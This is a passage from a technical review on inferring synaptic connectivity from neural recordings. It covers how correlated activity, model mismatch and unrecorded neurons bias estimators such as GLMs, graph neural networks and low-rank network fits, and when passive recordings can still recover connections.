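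The false coupling arises because x_2 is a useful substitute for x_1. The regression has only a noisy recording of x_1, and x_2, which is highly correlated with x_1, provides independent evidence about x_1's true activity. At a correlation of 0.95, x_2 is nearly as good a guide to that activity as the noisy recording, so the regression gives the two signals nearly equal weight. These weights are right for predicting y, but they don't reflect the wiring.

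Strong correlation also increases random error, but more data can reduce that. Suppose y has its own noise with variance 1. If x_1 were recorded exactly, 10,000 independent snapshots would give an inferred coupling from x_2 of 0 ± 0.03 at a correlation of 0.95 and 0 ± 0.01 at a correlation of 0.2, so the stronger correlation requires about ten times as much data for the same precision. With measurement noise, the inferred coupling at a correlation of 0.95 is 0.48 ± 0.02. A million snapshots would reduce the uncertainty to ± 0.002 but leave the estimate at 0.48, so the experimenter would become more certain of a connection that doesn't exist.

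Testing the model on new data would not expose the mistake. In the same example, including x_2 lowers the variance of the prediction error from 1.09 to 1.05, and it would also lower it on held-out data. The coefficient is highly significant, and a prediction-based measure such as Granger causality would also be above zero.

### Where strong correlation enters the mathematics

The same argument works for any number of neurons. Write the activity of the receiving neuron as

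y = Σ_j w_j x_j + m + noise

where the w_j are the true weights, the x_j are the recorded activities, and m is everything that the linear model leaves out or gets wrong. Let C be the covariance matrix of the recorded activities and let δ be the list of covariances between m and each of them. With unlimited data, linear regression returns

inferred couplings = w + C⁻¹δ

If the model is correct, m is zero, so δ is zero and the regression recovers w. Otherwise, the error is C⁻¹δ, which does not depend on the length of the recording. In the three-neuron example, the recorded x_1 is the true x_1 plus measurement noise, so m is minus that noise. The covariance of m is −0.1 with the recorded x_1 and 0 with x_2. At a correlation of 0.95, multiplying these covariances by C⁻¹ gives errors of −0.51 and +0.48.

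When neurons are highly correlated, some combinations of their activities hardly vary. For two neurons with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the difference between their activities has little variance when ρ is close to 1. Inverting the covariance matrix C multiplies any error in that direction by 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.2 and 20 at 0.95. If two neurons almost always do the same thing, the data contain few cases where only one is active, so small errors in the model can determine which neuron an effect is attributed to.

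The formula also means that a better model should help even if it isn't perfect. If the measurement noise in the example had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the false coupling at a correlation of 0.95 would be 0.09 instead of 0.48.

The errors in the ring simulations come from a mismatch between how the simulated neurons turn input into spikes and how the fitted model assumes they do. Spike times are exact, so measurement noise does not contribute. Yoon tested two versions of the network. In the threshold version, a neuron fires whenever its input crosses the threshold. In the Poisson version, spikes are random, and the firing rate is zero below the threshold and rises in proportion to the input above it. A GLM with an exponential function assumes that every input multiplies the firing rate and that the rate never reaches zero. It therefore makes mistakes that depend on where the bumps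 are, particularly for neurons in the silent gaps. Any neuron whose activity helps locate the bumps can help correct those mistakes, and in the strong regime this includes neurons all around the ring.

Das and Fiete call such a mismatch inevitable when modeling the real world, which is hard to dispute because no one has an exact equation for a living neuron. But mismatch does not always do much harm. Ghio and Saad, for example, still got an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 on 40 integrate-and-fire neurons that did not follow their model. A later section explains when mismatch is harmless.

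### Does the error depend on the ring?

A ring in which every neuron has the same connections is unusually orderly, and its bumps produce unusually strong correlations between distant neurons. But the mismatch argument requires only strong correlations, not a ring. It also fits the low error rate that Zaytsev and colleagues got with a GLM on identical integrate-and-fire neurons, because their model was also wrong but there was little correlation to magnify the error.

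*A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) had earlier reported similar errors in a network with a different structure. The simulated network had weak, sparse connections and a few "command" neurons that strongly drove the rest, and many neurons often fired together. The inferred connections did not match the true ones, even for the weak connections, which the method could infer in an ordinary network. The paper concludes that accurate inference requires varied activity patterns. This case is weaker evidence for a permanent bias, because a recording dominated by one repeated event may contain too little information, and a much longer recording might provide enough.

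*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* studies models that estimate both the coupling between neurons and each neuron's response to a stimulus. It finds that unobserved activity that persists over time also causes systematic errors, and that these errors are worse in systems with stronger coupling.

Real circuits may be strongly recurrent. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* fitted a network model to statistics of the variances and covariances in brain recordings, and the fit required strong recurrence, about 0.82 on the paper's scale. When the recurrence was 0.1, adjusting the external input could reproduce two of the three statistics, but not the third. This suggests that weakly recurrent networks may be too easy a test for inference methods. It doesn't show that the recorded circuit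 forms bumps, since a network can be strongly recurrent without a regular pattern of activity.

Some conclusions, such as those about the overall strength of recurrence, may hold even if individual couplings are wrong. *Recurrent circuit dynamics underlie persistent activity in the macaque frontoparietal network* simulates a bump network for working memory, varying only the strength of the excitatory recurrent connections, and fits a GLM to samples of 20 neurons. It concludes that different recurrent strengths could explain why the inferred couplings differed between two areas of monkey cortex. This conclusion doesn't require every coupling to match a synapse. But stronger recurrence also produces more false couplings, so part of the increase in inferred coupling could come from this bias.

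The mathematical results that support inferring connectivity from correlations tend not to cover strong recurrence. Wakhloo and Mizera's equations, for example, assume there are no nonlinear collective dynamics, which probably excludes a ring network with bumps of activity. They note that the same network can satisfy this condition with one set of inputs and violate it with another. Das and Fiete's proposed remedy also involves changing the network's state, by recording just after a strong suppressive input. How well that works is covered in a later section.

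### A more flexible estimator

If mismatch causes the error, an estimator that can learn the network's true dynamics should do better. Yoon tested a graph neural network (GNN), a type of machine-learning model that passes signals between connected nodes. Each neuron is a node, and the model learns the strengths of the connections along with the rules for turning input into spikes:

1. For each neuron, one part of the model compresses its whole spike train into a short list of numbers.
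2. A small neural network takes the lists of two neurons and returns a coupling w_ij. It repeats this for every pair.
3. The other part of the model encodes each neuron's spikes over the last 20 milliseconds and computes a message for every pair of neurons.
4. It multiplies each message by the coupling w_ij and adds up the messages that arrive at each neuron.
5. A recurrent unit, which retains information from earlier time steps, combines this sum with the neuron's own state and predicts its firing rate at the next step.
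6. Training adjusts all the parts together to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible.

Training never uses the true weights. After training, the couplings from step 2 serve as the inferred wiring. A GLM only adds filtered spikes and takes an exponential, but in this model the effect of one neuron's spikes on another can depend on both neurons' past activity.

Yoon trained the GNN three times from different random starting points and compared its average error with that of the GLM:

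| Simulated network | GNN error | GLM error |
|---|---|---|
| Several bumps, threshold spiking | 0.061 | 0.244 |
| Several bumps, Poisson spiking | 0.049 | 0.238 |
| Several bumps with an external cue, threshold spiking | 0.073 | 0.259 |
| Several bumps with an external cue, Poisson spiking | 0.058 | 0.245 |
| One bump with an external cue, threshold spiking | 0.048 | 0.125 |
| One bump with an external cue, Poisson spiking | 0.043 | 0.117 |

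Without an external cue, the GNN's error was 75% lower than the GLM's for threshold spiking and 79% lower for Poisson spiking. With the GNN, the false dips and stripes largely disappeared. Two other methods, which group neurons by shared patterns of activity, had errors between 0.76 and 0.80. They weren't designed to infer connections, and their results mainly show how poorly correlations reflect the wiring.

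The GNN also predicted spikes better than the GLM, by 0.88 to 0.70 bits per spike in the threshold network. This fits the idea that it had learned a more accurate model of the dynamics. But better prediction doesn't always mean better inference. Adding the external cue raised the GNN's prediction score to 0.92, while its weight error rose from 0.061 to 0.073. Yoon suggests that the cue determined much of the spike timing, so less of it depended on the recurrent weights.

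To test whether weaker correlations reduce the error, Yoon replaced the Mexican-hat profile with narrow excitation and broad inhibition, so that only one bump formed and distant neurons no longer fired together. The GLM's error fell by about half, as Das and Fiete's account predicts. But this change also altered the wiring, and the new profile is broad and smooth, which may make it easier to fit. Reducing r would have been a cleaner test because it leaves the wiring diagram unchanged.

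### How far does this result generalize?

The GNN can only return symmetric couplings, so w_ij always equals w_ji. The real weights in the Mexican-hat ring are also symmetric, because each weight depends only on the distance between two neurons. Assuming symmetry therefore halves the number of couplings to infer, from 9,900 to 4,950, without introducing any error.

The same assumption of symmetry would fit most circuits badly. If neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and receives nothing back, the closest symmetric estimate is half the true weight in each direction. In a network with only one-way connections, even the best symmetric estimate would have an error of √0.5, or about 0.71, on Yoon's scale. A pair in which one neuron excites the other and the other inhibits it is worse still, because no symmetric coupling can have both signs. Inferring direction was one of the main reasons to use time order,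 and these experiments don't test it. One could let the GNN return different couplings in the two directions, but it would then have to separate them using the data alone.

The scoring is also lenient. Yoon aligns the rows of the inferred matrix and averages them, then rescales the whole matrix so that this average best fits the true profile. Rescaling is reasonable because the GNN's couplings have no natural unit, but it means the error measures only the shape of the profile. In a real experiment, no true profile would be available for the fit. The external cue is also unusual because the simulation rotates the recurrent weights as the cue changes, whereas a real stimulus would more naturally act as an additional input to neurons with fixed connections.

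Unlike the usual GLM, the one in this comparison fits a single weight profile, shifted around the ring for each neuron, and uses one time filter for all pairs. A shared profile is correct for this network and should help the GLM, while the GNN had to infer each pair's coupling separately. But the GLM also lacked the usual term for a neuron's own past spikes, which might have improved its fit. The GNN therefore beat one particular GLM, and a full GLM might do better or worse.

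It is also unclear which feature of the GNN lowered its error. The flexible spike model may have reduced the mismatch, but the symmetry constraint and the use of one learned rule for every pair may also have helped. Flexibility alone doesn't seem to be enough. NetFormer, another neural-network method, had a much larger error on the same benchmark, which Yoon attributes to its lack of a separate step for passing messages through a learned weight matrix.

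The experiments also don't show whether the GNN removes the bias or only reduces it, because all the simulated recordings lasted eight minutes. The remaining error of about 0.05 should shrink with longer recordings if it comes from limited data, but level off if it comes from mismatch. Simulating the same network for 8, 80 and 800 minutes would distinguish the two.

Even a model that predicts every spike as well as possible might have the wrong couplings, because different circuits can produce similar activity. Yoon acknowledges this and claims only to infer one circuit consistent with the spikes. He suggests that the method could work with other layouts, since its training objective doesn't require a ring, but his simulated tests all used rings.

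Yoon also applied the GNN to recordings of 19 head-direction cells in the thalamus of mice. Each of these cells fires most when the animal faces a particular direction. The inferred connections were excitatory between cells with similar preferred directions and inhibitory between others, as theories of a ring circuit predict. This is weak evidence for such a circuit, because cells with similar preferred directions fire together whether they excite each other or merely receive the same input. The 19 cells are also a small part of any circuit that could produce this activity.

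## What happens when most of the neurons are not recorded?

In the ring simulations, inference failed even though the recording included every neuron. Most real recordings include only a small fraction of the circuit, and the unrecorded neurons cause further errors. A hidden neuron can relay signals from one recorded neuron to another, or it can drive both. In a linear network, simple algebra separates these two effects.

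### Removing hidden neurons from the equations

Take the linear model x = Wx + ξ again and split the neurons into an observed group (o) and a hidden group (h). The weight matrix splits into four blocks. W_oo contains the connections among observed neurons, W_hh those among hidden neurons, W_ho those from observed to hidden neurons, and W_oh those from hidden to observed neurons. The model becomes

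x_o = W_oo x_o + W_oh x_h + ξ_o

x_h = W_ho x_o + W_hh x_h + ξ_h

The second equation gives x_h = (I − W_hh)⁻¹(W_ho x_o + ξ_h). Substituting this into the first leaves an equation for the observed neurons alone, x_o = W_eff x_o + ξ_eff, with

W_eff = W_oo + W_oh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ W_ho

ξ_eff = ξ_o + W_oh (I − W_hh)⁻¹ ξ_h

The observed neurons therefore behave exactly like a smaller network with weights W_eff and noise ξ_eff. The first term of W_eff is the true wiring, and the second adds every path that leaves the observed group and comes back. From right to left, W_ho carries the signal to the hidden neurons, the inverse (equal to I + W_hh + W_hh² + …) passes it along every route among them, and W_oh returns it. A path that returns to the neuron it started from makes that neuron appear to excite or inhibit itself.

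Suppose neuron 1 drives a hidden neuron h, which drives neuron 2, both with weights of 0.5. Neuron 1 has no synapse onto neuron 2, but the effective coupling from 1 to 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If h also excites itself with a weight of 0.8, the inverse becomes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and the effective coupling rises to 1.25, which is larger than any weight in the network. Hidden neurons can also mask a connection. If h does not excite itself and inhibits neuron 2 with a weight of −0.5, it cancels a real synapse of 0.25 from 1 to 2, and the effective coupling is 0.

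In a network that evolves in time, the paths take different numbers of steps. With the self-exciting hidden neuron, a change in neuron 1 affects neuron 2 by 0.25 after two steps, 0.2 after three, 0.16 after four and so on, for a total of 1.25. A slowly decaying coupling filter may therefore come from hidden recurrence rather than a slow synapse. In the masked example, the effect is +0.25 after one step and −0.25 after two, so an estimator that uses timing could still detect the effect.

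### Hidden drivers and false one-way links

The noise variables in ξ_eff are also generally correlated, because the noise of one hidden neuron can reach several observed ones. If a hidden neuron h drives observed neurons 1 and 2, W_eff contains no coupling between them, but an estimator that assumes independent noise will infer one.

Using time order doesn't solve this. In an earlier example, neuron 3 drove neuron 1 after one step and neuron 2 after two, and conditional Granger causality correctly returned 0 because the recording included neuron 3. If neuron 3 isn't recorded, neuron 1's activity still has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.25 with neuron 2's activity one step later, so lagged regression infers a coupling of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 from 1 to 2 and 0 from 2 to 1. A real one-way synapse of 0.2 from 1 to 2, with noise variances of 1.25 for neuron 1 and 1.2 for neuron 2, would produce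 exactly the same statistics if the noise is Gaussian, so no amount of data from these two neurons could distinguish the two circuits.

If the hidden driver instead reaches both neurons after one step and keeps 80% of its activity from step to step, a one-step regression gives false couplings of about 0.23 in both directions.

In the chain through h, the inferred coupling describes a real but indirect influence, because making neuron 1 fire would change neuron 2's activity, but with a hidden driver, it would have no effect on neuron 2.

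### Hidden paths in spiking networks

Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived a formula of the same form for nonlinear spiking networks. For a recorded sender r′ and receiver r, it gives the effective coupling at each frequency ω:

J_eff(ω) = J_rr′(ω) + Σ_h,h′ J_rh(ω) Γ_hh′(ω) J_h′r′(ω)

Here Γ_hh′ is the response of hidden neuron h to a small extra input to hidden neuron h′, including all paths through other hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron on a path multiplies the signal by its gain, so the effective coupling also depends on the state of the hidden network.

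The formula is approximate because it replaces the input from the hidden neurons with its average, given the recorded spikes, and ignores fluctuations around that average. Brinkman and colleagues also assume that the experimenter can measure the effective couplings without error. Their results therefore cover paths through hidden neurons but not common input from them, and an estimator that uses passive recordings would probably do worse.

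They first applied the formula to a circuit in which neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. With neuron 3 hidden, the effective coupling from 1 to 2 is excitatory at first and then inhibitory, because the inhibition through neuron 3 arrives later. Experimenters have measured a similar response in real neurons. No single synapse in the model both excites and inhibits, so this shape could be a clue that a hidden neuron is involved.

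However, the effective coupling from neuron 1 to neuron 2 doesn't reveal which hidden circuit is responsible. In the first version, hidden neuron 3 also inhibits itself after firing. Brinkman and colleagues removed this self-inhibition and added a second hidden neuron that is excited by neuron 1 and inhibits neuron 3. After they tuned the weights, the effective coupling was nearly the same.

### How large is the distortion?

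Brinkman and colleagues then calculated effective couplings in networks of 1,000 neurons with 20% of pairs connected. They compared "weak" synapses, whose strength shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of neurons N grows, with "strong" ones, whose strength shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With weak synapses, hidden paths had almost no effect, even when most of the network was hidden. With strong synapses, the typical error was up to half the typical size of the true weights.

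A rough count of paths explains the difference. In a fully connected network, there are about N two-step paths between any two neurons. If each weight has size w and a random sign, these paths partly cancel, and their sum is about √N × w². This is √N × w times the size of a direct connection. The ratio stays constant as N grows if w is proportional to 1/√N, but shrinks if w is proportional to 1/N. If the weights were instead all positive and equal to 1/N, nothing would cancel, and the two-step paths would add up to 1/N, as much as a direct connection before accounting for gain.

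For strong synapses, Brinkman and colleagues derived an approximate formula that counts hidden paths of up to three steps. With their settings, it gives these errors, relative to the standard deviation of the true weights:

| Share of neurons recorded | Medium strength (J_0 = 0.5) | Highest strength (J_0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.44 |

J_0 scales all the weights, and the network becomes unstable when J_0 exceeds about 1. The error depends on the share of neurons recorded, not their number, so recording 1,000 of 100,000 neurons gives no smaller an error than recording 10 of 1,000. Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments on cultured neurons that fit the strong scaling better than the weak one, which suggests that the larger errors are the relevant ones.

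The error of 0.5 is relative to the standard deviation of all the true weights, including the zeros for the 80% of pairs that are unconnected. Relative to the standard deviation of the real connections alone, the error is only about 0.22. If the errors are bell-shaped, a threshold at half the standard deviation of the real connections would find about 63% of them with a precision of about 86%. Hidden paths alone would therefore leave a usable wiring diagram, provided the estimator measured the effective couplings accurately.

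The time course can still be misleading. In one example, three recorded neurons out of 1,000 had four real connections among them. Three of these connections kept roughly their true time course, but one purely excitatory connection appeared to switch to inhibition. The other pairs also had small effective couplings, because a large random network almost always contains some path from one neuron to another.

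Tests of real estimators also include common input. *Inferring and validating mechanistic models of neural microcircuits based on spike-train data* reports tests of three methods on 20 neurons from simulated networks of 1,000. All three worked well when 10% of pairs were connected, but the task became harder at 30%. Two neurons share about 10 inputs on average at the lower density and about 90 at the higher, nearly all of them hidden. Gupta, Neveu and Byrne (2026) report in *Graph neural network approach for inferring neuronal connectivity* that their CircuitGNN method remained robust with 20% or 40% of the neurons hidden. That would be useful for small invertebrate circuits, but the hidden share in a cortical recording is usually far higher.

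### Recording different neurons at different times

A microscope that can't record the whole circuit at once can record different parts in turn. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015) proposed this in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, by analogy with shotgun sequencing, which reads a genome in overlapping fragments.

The linear estimator W = C(1)C(0)⁻¹ needs the covariances of all the neurons, but each covariance involves only two of them. An experimenter can therefore estimate the two matrices pair by pair and then compute W from them, even if no recording includes the whole network. Soudry and colleagues derived an approximation to the GLM likelihood that also needs only average firing rates and pairwise covariances. They also tried filling in the missing spikes, but this took much longer and barely improved the results.

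Every pair of neurons has to appear together in some recording. Moving the microscope across the tissue doesn't achieve this, because distant neurons would never appear in the same recording. Soudry and colleagues suggest recording random blocks of neurons or using two scanners that move at different speeds.

In one simulated network of 50 neurons, 16 had no connections to one another but received many common inputs from the other 34. Recording only those 16 led to many falsely inferred connections, which remained even with 500 million time bins. Recording a changing set of 16 neurons from the whole network gave a good estimate of the connectivity, including the absence of connections among the original 16.

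One test used a more realistic 5.5 hours of data, with only 2 of the 50 neurons recorded at a time. The inferred weights correlated with the true ones at about 0.84, and the method got the sign wrong for only 4 of the 448 real connections. It also worked on integrate-and-fire neurons, except that the weights were off by an overall scale factor and there were errors in how each neuron affected itself.

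Larger networks need much more time. The required recording length grows in proportion to the number of neurons and to 1/p², where p is the share recorded at any moment, because two neurons appear together only a fraction p² of the time. In a network with 1,000 recordable neurons and 200 that were always hidden, 5.5 hours gave these results for excitatory connections of about median strength:

| Share recorded at a time | Connections detected | Time for as much data per pair as a full recording |
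|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 5.5 hours |
| 20% | 34.9% | about 140 hours |
| 10% | 16.1% | 550 hours |

The last column follows from the 1/p² rule. Shotgun recording therefore replaces a permanent bias with random error, which is worthwhile if the experiment can run long enough. But the wiring and activity statistics must stay stable throughout, which is hard to guarantee over weeks in an animal that learns, sleeps and moves. Neurons that the microscope cannot reach also remain hidden.

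### Including hidden neurons in the model

The analyst can also add hidden units to the model and infer their connections along with the others. Tyrcha and Hertz (2014), in *Network Inference with Hidden Units*, did this with a kinetic Ising model of 18 visible and 2 hidden units. After fitting to 10,000 time steps, the model had the wrong sign for every connection to and from one hidden unit. Reversing these signs, along with the unit's activity, does not affect the visible units, so both versions fit the data equally well.

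Swapping the labels of hidden units also gives an equivalent model. Combined with sign flips, this makes 2ⁿ × n! equivalent models for n hidden units, or 8 for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten. The ambiguity does limited damage because neither change affects the couplings among the visible units. When Tyrcha and Hertz started the fit with the correct signs, it ended close to the true network.

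A more serious limitation is that the analyst has to choose the number of hidden units. Tyrcha and Hertz knew this number for their simulated networks, which had no connections between hidden units. They consider it impractical to infer all the connections of a hidden population much larger than the recorded one, and suggest using a few units to represent whole populations, such as unrecorded inhibitory cells. This may reduce errors from common input, but the model's hidden connections don't correspond to individual synapses.

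### Recurrent models fitted to recorded activity

Many researchers now train a recurrent neural network to reproduce recorded activity, then study the trained network in place of the circuit. They usually hope to learn how the circuit works, for example how it stores a memory, without recovering every synapse. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this goal is realistic.

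Both simulated circuits add up an input over time and store the total. In a line attractor, one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to offset its natural decay, so it stays at the level the input brought it to. In a feedforward chain, each pattern passes the signal on to the next. No pattern sustains itself, so the memory lasts only as long as the signal takes to travel along the chain.

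Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each of two circuits and fitted a linear model with five internal variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well and both were line attractors, but only the first circuit was one. In each model, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, far above the ratio of 2 that earlier work had accepted as evidence of a line attractor.

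Their formula for a noise-driven linear network can be used to calculate the error in a simple case. Suppose leaky neurons form a chain, each receiving independent noise and driving the next with a weight of 1, and the experimenter records only the last one. With unlimited data, the best one-neuron model has a self-coupling of 1 − 1/V, where V is the recorded neuron's variance divided by that of an isolated neuron.

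| Neurons in the chain | True self-coupling | Inferred self-coupling | Apparent memory, relative to one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 35.7 |

The activity of the last neuron changes slowly because signals arrive from far up the chain. A model with one neuron has no chain, so self-excitation is the only way it can reproduce slow activity. The same problem affects any model with far fewer units than the circuit, including models that researchers keep small to make them easier to interpret.

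Partial recording can still reveal the right mechanism. When the simulated circuit had symmetric connections, models fitted to 5% of its neurons correctly showed whether it was a line attractor. But an experimenter who finds a line attractor can't tell from the fit alone which kind of circuit produced it. In nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues also found false stable states and false repeating cycles. They recommend checking such conclusions by perturbing the circuit directly.

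### Many weight matrices for the same activity

Even a model with the right dynamics can have the wrong weights. Suppose two neurons always have equal activity and both connect to a third. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the third neuron the same input as weights of 1 and 0, or 2 and −1. More generally, if a large network's activity is always a combination of a few patterns, any change to the weights that preserves the input each neuron receives from those patterns leaves the activity unchanged.

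Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, studied this ambiguity in low-rank recurrent networks. These networks build their weight matrix from a small number of patterns:

J = (1/K) M Nᵀ

K is the number of neurons. Each row of M describes how the shared patterns drive one neuron, and the same row of N describes how that neuron's activity feeds back into them. The activity then depends on only a few internal variables, one for each pattern.

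The recorded activity does not uniquely determine M and N. The internal variables can be stretched or mixed without changing any neuron's activity, as long as M and N change to compensate. If the external input is constant, changes in M or in the neurons' baselines can also offset a change in its effect. In a very large network, only the average of N among neurons with the same M, input weights and baseline affects the dynamics. Individual neurons' values of N can vary in any way that preserves this average, so infinitely many weight matrices produce the same activity.

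Instead of choosing one matrix, Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues infer a probability distribution over connections. Their method, Connector, works as follows:

1. Train a low-rank network on the recorded activity by an existing method.
2. Learn the distribution of each neuron's row of M, input weights and baseline with a continuous normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution.
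3. Estimate the average feedback weights by regression, with a penalty that sets any part the activity doesn't constrain to zero.
4. Add random variation around this average, using the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond the chosen constraints.

Sampling from the result gives new networks, of any size, with approximately the same dynamics. Features that all these networks share may be required for the computation, while those that vary may be arbitrary. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues validated the method on simulated networks with several stable states, repeating cycles or ring attractors, and applied it to recordings from rat frontal cortex.

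Sampling many networks represents the uncertainty better than a single weight matrix does, but it still depends on assumptions. The analyst has to choose how much the feedback weights vary around their average, because the data do not determine it. Connector also treats the recorded neurons as a sample of a larger circuit. If the first step fits a network with the wrong mechanism because of partial recording, as in the feedforward chain, every network that Connector samples will also have the wrong mechanism.

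Anatomical maps can narrow the range of possible models. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that recording a small number of neurons is enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance when the wiring is known, but that the predictions failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the size of the network.

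A map of connections can help even without their strengths. In a simulated zebrafish circuit, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity (2026)* compared a model that could use any connections with one given a list of the allowed connections from one population of neurons to another. The unrestricted model largely missed the first population's influence on the second and relied on false recurrent connections within the second. The restricted model recovered the signs and the pattern of strengths. It only had to infer how strong the connections were, since the list showed where they could be.

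## When can passive recordings recover the connections?

The errors in the ring network came from a mismatch between the circuit and the estimator's model, and no model matches a living circuit exactly. But some mismatches only distort the strengths of the inferred connections, without creating false ones. In large networks with irregular activity, one method can even infer connections without a model of how the neurons fire.

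### A mismatch that creates no false connections

Suppose each neuron's activity passes through a nonlinear function f before it reaches the other neurons:

x(t+1) = W f(x(t)) + ξ(t+1)

For example, f could be tanh, which is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and +1. The noise ξ is independent of earlier activity. An experimenter who doesn't know about f uses linear lagged regression, C(1)C(0)⁻¹. In the linear model, C(1) was WC(0), but here it is W times the matrix of covariances between f(x) and x.

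If the activities are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, this matrix is closely related to C(0). Split the activity of any neuron k into a part proportional to x_j and a remainder that is uncorrelated with x_j. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder is also uncorrelated with f(x_j). Only the proportional part is left, which gives

Cov(f(x_j), x_k) = d_j Cov(x_j, x_k)

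The factor d_j is the average slope of f over neuron j's activity, and it is the same for every k. This is the Stein–Price identity. With the factors d_j on the diagonal of a matrix D, C(1) = WDC(0), so the estimator returns

C(1) C(0)⁻¹ = WD

Every connection from neuron j is multiplied by the same number, the average slope d_j, and a weight of zero stays zero. For tanh, d_j is about 0.83 if the sender's activity has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 0.37 if the standard deviation is 2. A true weight of 0.5 would therefore appear as 0.41 from the first sender and 0.18 from the second, so the inferred strengths are comparable only among connections from the same sender. A real connection can disappear if the average slope is zero, as it is for f(x) = x².

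Strong correlations don't make this error worse. In general, the inferred couplings are w + C⁻¹δ, and in the ring, inverting C magnified small errors. Here δ = C(D − I)w, so C⁻¹ cancels C and leaves an error of (D − I)w.

Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, applied this argument to simulated networks of up to 30 neurons. With 12 neurons, the recovery error was 0.094 with a tanh nonlinearity and about 0.19 without one, compared with about 0.54 for guessing. Tanh keeps the activity within bounds, whereas activity in the linear network drifted so widely that the covariance matrix became hard to invert accurately.

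Simeon found that the input's dependence on earlier activity caused an error 3.5 times as large as the one from the nonlinearity. This dependence arose because some of the input came from a simulated rhythm generator that responded to the network's current state. The Gaussian assumption is also only approximate in these networks, and it is wrong for spike trains, which consist of zeros and ones.

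### Why a spiking network can behave like a linear one

When a neuron adds up many weak inputs, their sum is nearly Gaussian, even if the neuron's output is not. Wakhloo and Mizera use this to extend the argument to spikes.

The analysis splits each neuron's output into a part proportional to its input and a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the input, for the same reason as before. Two neurons' remainders can still be correlated because their inputs are, but the correlation between remainders is proportional to the square of the correlation between inputs. In a network of N neurons, input correlations are typically about 1/√N. For 1,000 neurons, that is roughly 0.03, and its square is 0.001. The remainders therefore act almost like independent noise, even if nothing in the network is random.

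This gives an equation of the same form as the one for the linear network:

C = GΛG†, where G = (I − V)⁻¹

Every matrix now depends on the frequency ω. C_ij(ω) is the cross-correlogram of neurons i and j broken down into frequencies. V_ij(ω) is the effective coupling from j to i, including the receiver's gain. Λ is diagonal and contains the strength of each neuron's independent fluctuations. † means transposing a matrix and taking the complex conjugate of each entry, which reverses time.

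The rule that turns input into spikes enters the equation only through the gains and the neurons' own fluctuations, so an estimator based on the equation doesn't need to assume a particular spiking model.

In *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, Clark (2026) derives a similar result for large networks with independent random couplings. The networks' covariances match those of a linear network with the same couplings and independent noise, and simulations confirmed this. The result supports the theory but does not by itself show how to recover the connections from a partial recording.

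### Direct connections leave faster traces

Expanding G as a series of paths, as in the linear model, gives

C = Λ + [VΛ + ΛV†] + [V²Λ + Λ(V†)² + VΛV†] + …

As before, the first bracket contains the direct connections, and the second contains two-step relays and common input, including those that involve unrecorded neurons.

Each step along a path smooths the signal. A synaptic current lasts several milliseconds, and the receiving cell's membrane averages its input over a longer time, so rapid fluctuations pass through only weakly. At high frequencies, the size of V_ij falls roughly as 1/ω^p, where p is 1.5 for integrate-and-fire neurons with simple synapses and white-noise input. A two-step path applies this smoothing twice, so its contribution falls as 1/ω³ for these neurons.

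Suppose the direct connection and all the two-step paths between two neurons contribute equally at some starting frequency in this range:

| Frequency, relative to the start | Direct contribution | Two-step contribution | Two-step share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 3% |

This is why direct connections produce sharper peaks in the correlogram than longer paths do. At high enough frequencies, the second bracket and everything after it become negligible, leaving

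C ≈ Λ + VΛ + ΛV†

Self-connections count as part of a neuron's own fluctuations, so the diagonal entries of V are zero and C_ii ≈ Λ_ii. For two different neurons, substituting this into the equation gives

C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

where * is the complex conjugate. The approximation contains only the two neurons' own spectra, their cross-spectrum and the two couplings between them. The experimenter can therefore work on one pair at a time without recording the rest of the network.

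The method relies on smoothing by synapses and membranes to distinguish a direct connection from common input. The earlier example, in which a hidden driver produced exactly the same statistics as a real synapse, does not contradict this because it had no smoothing. Each connection acted in a single time step, so its trace did not fade at high frequencies.

### How delays separate the two directions

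The approximation has two unknowns for each pair, V_ij and V_ji. They can be separated because a spike takes time to affect another neuron, so V_ij affects only the part of the correlogram where i fires after j, and V_ji only the part where j fires after i.

If each spike train had no temporal structure of its own, cutting the correlogram at zero would be enough. But a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike, for example, and such patterns spread the trace of a connection across both sides. Wakhloo and Mizera remove them by writing each neuron's spectrum as C_ii = c_i c_i*, where c_i contains no effects that precede their cause. Dividing the approximation by c_i c_j* gives

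C_ij / (c_i c_j*) = V_ij c_j/c_i + (V_ji c_i/c_j)*

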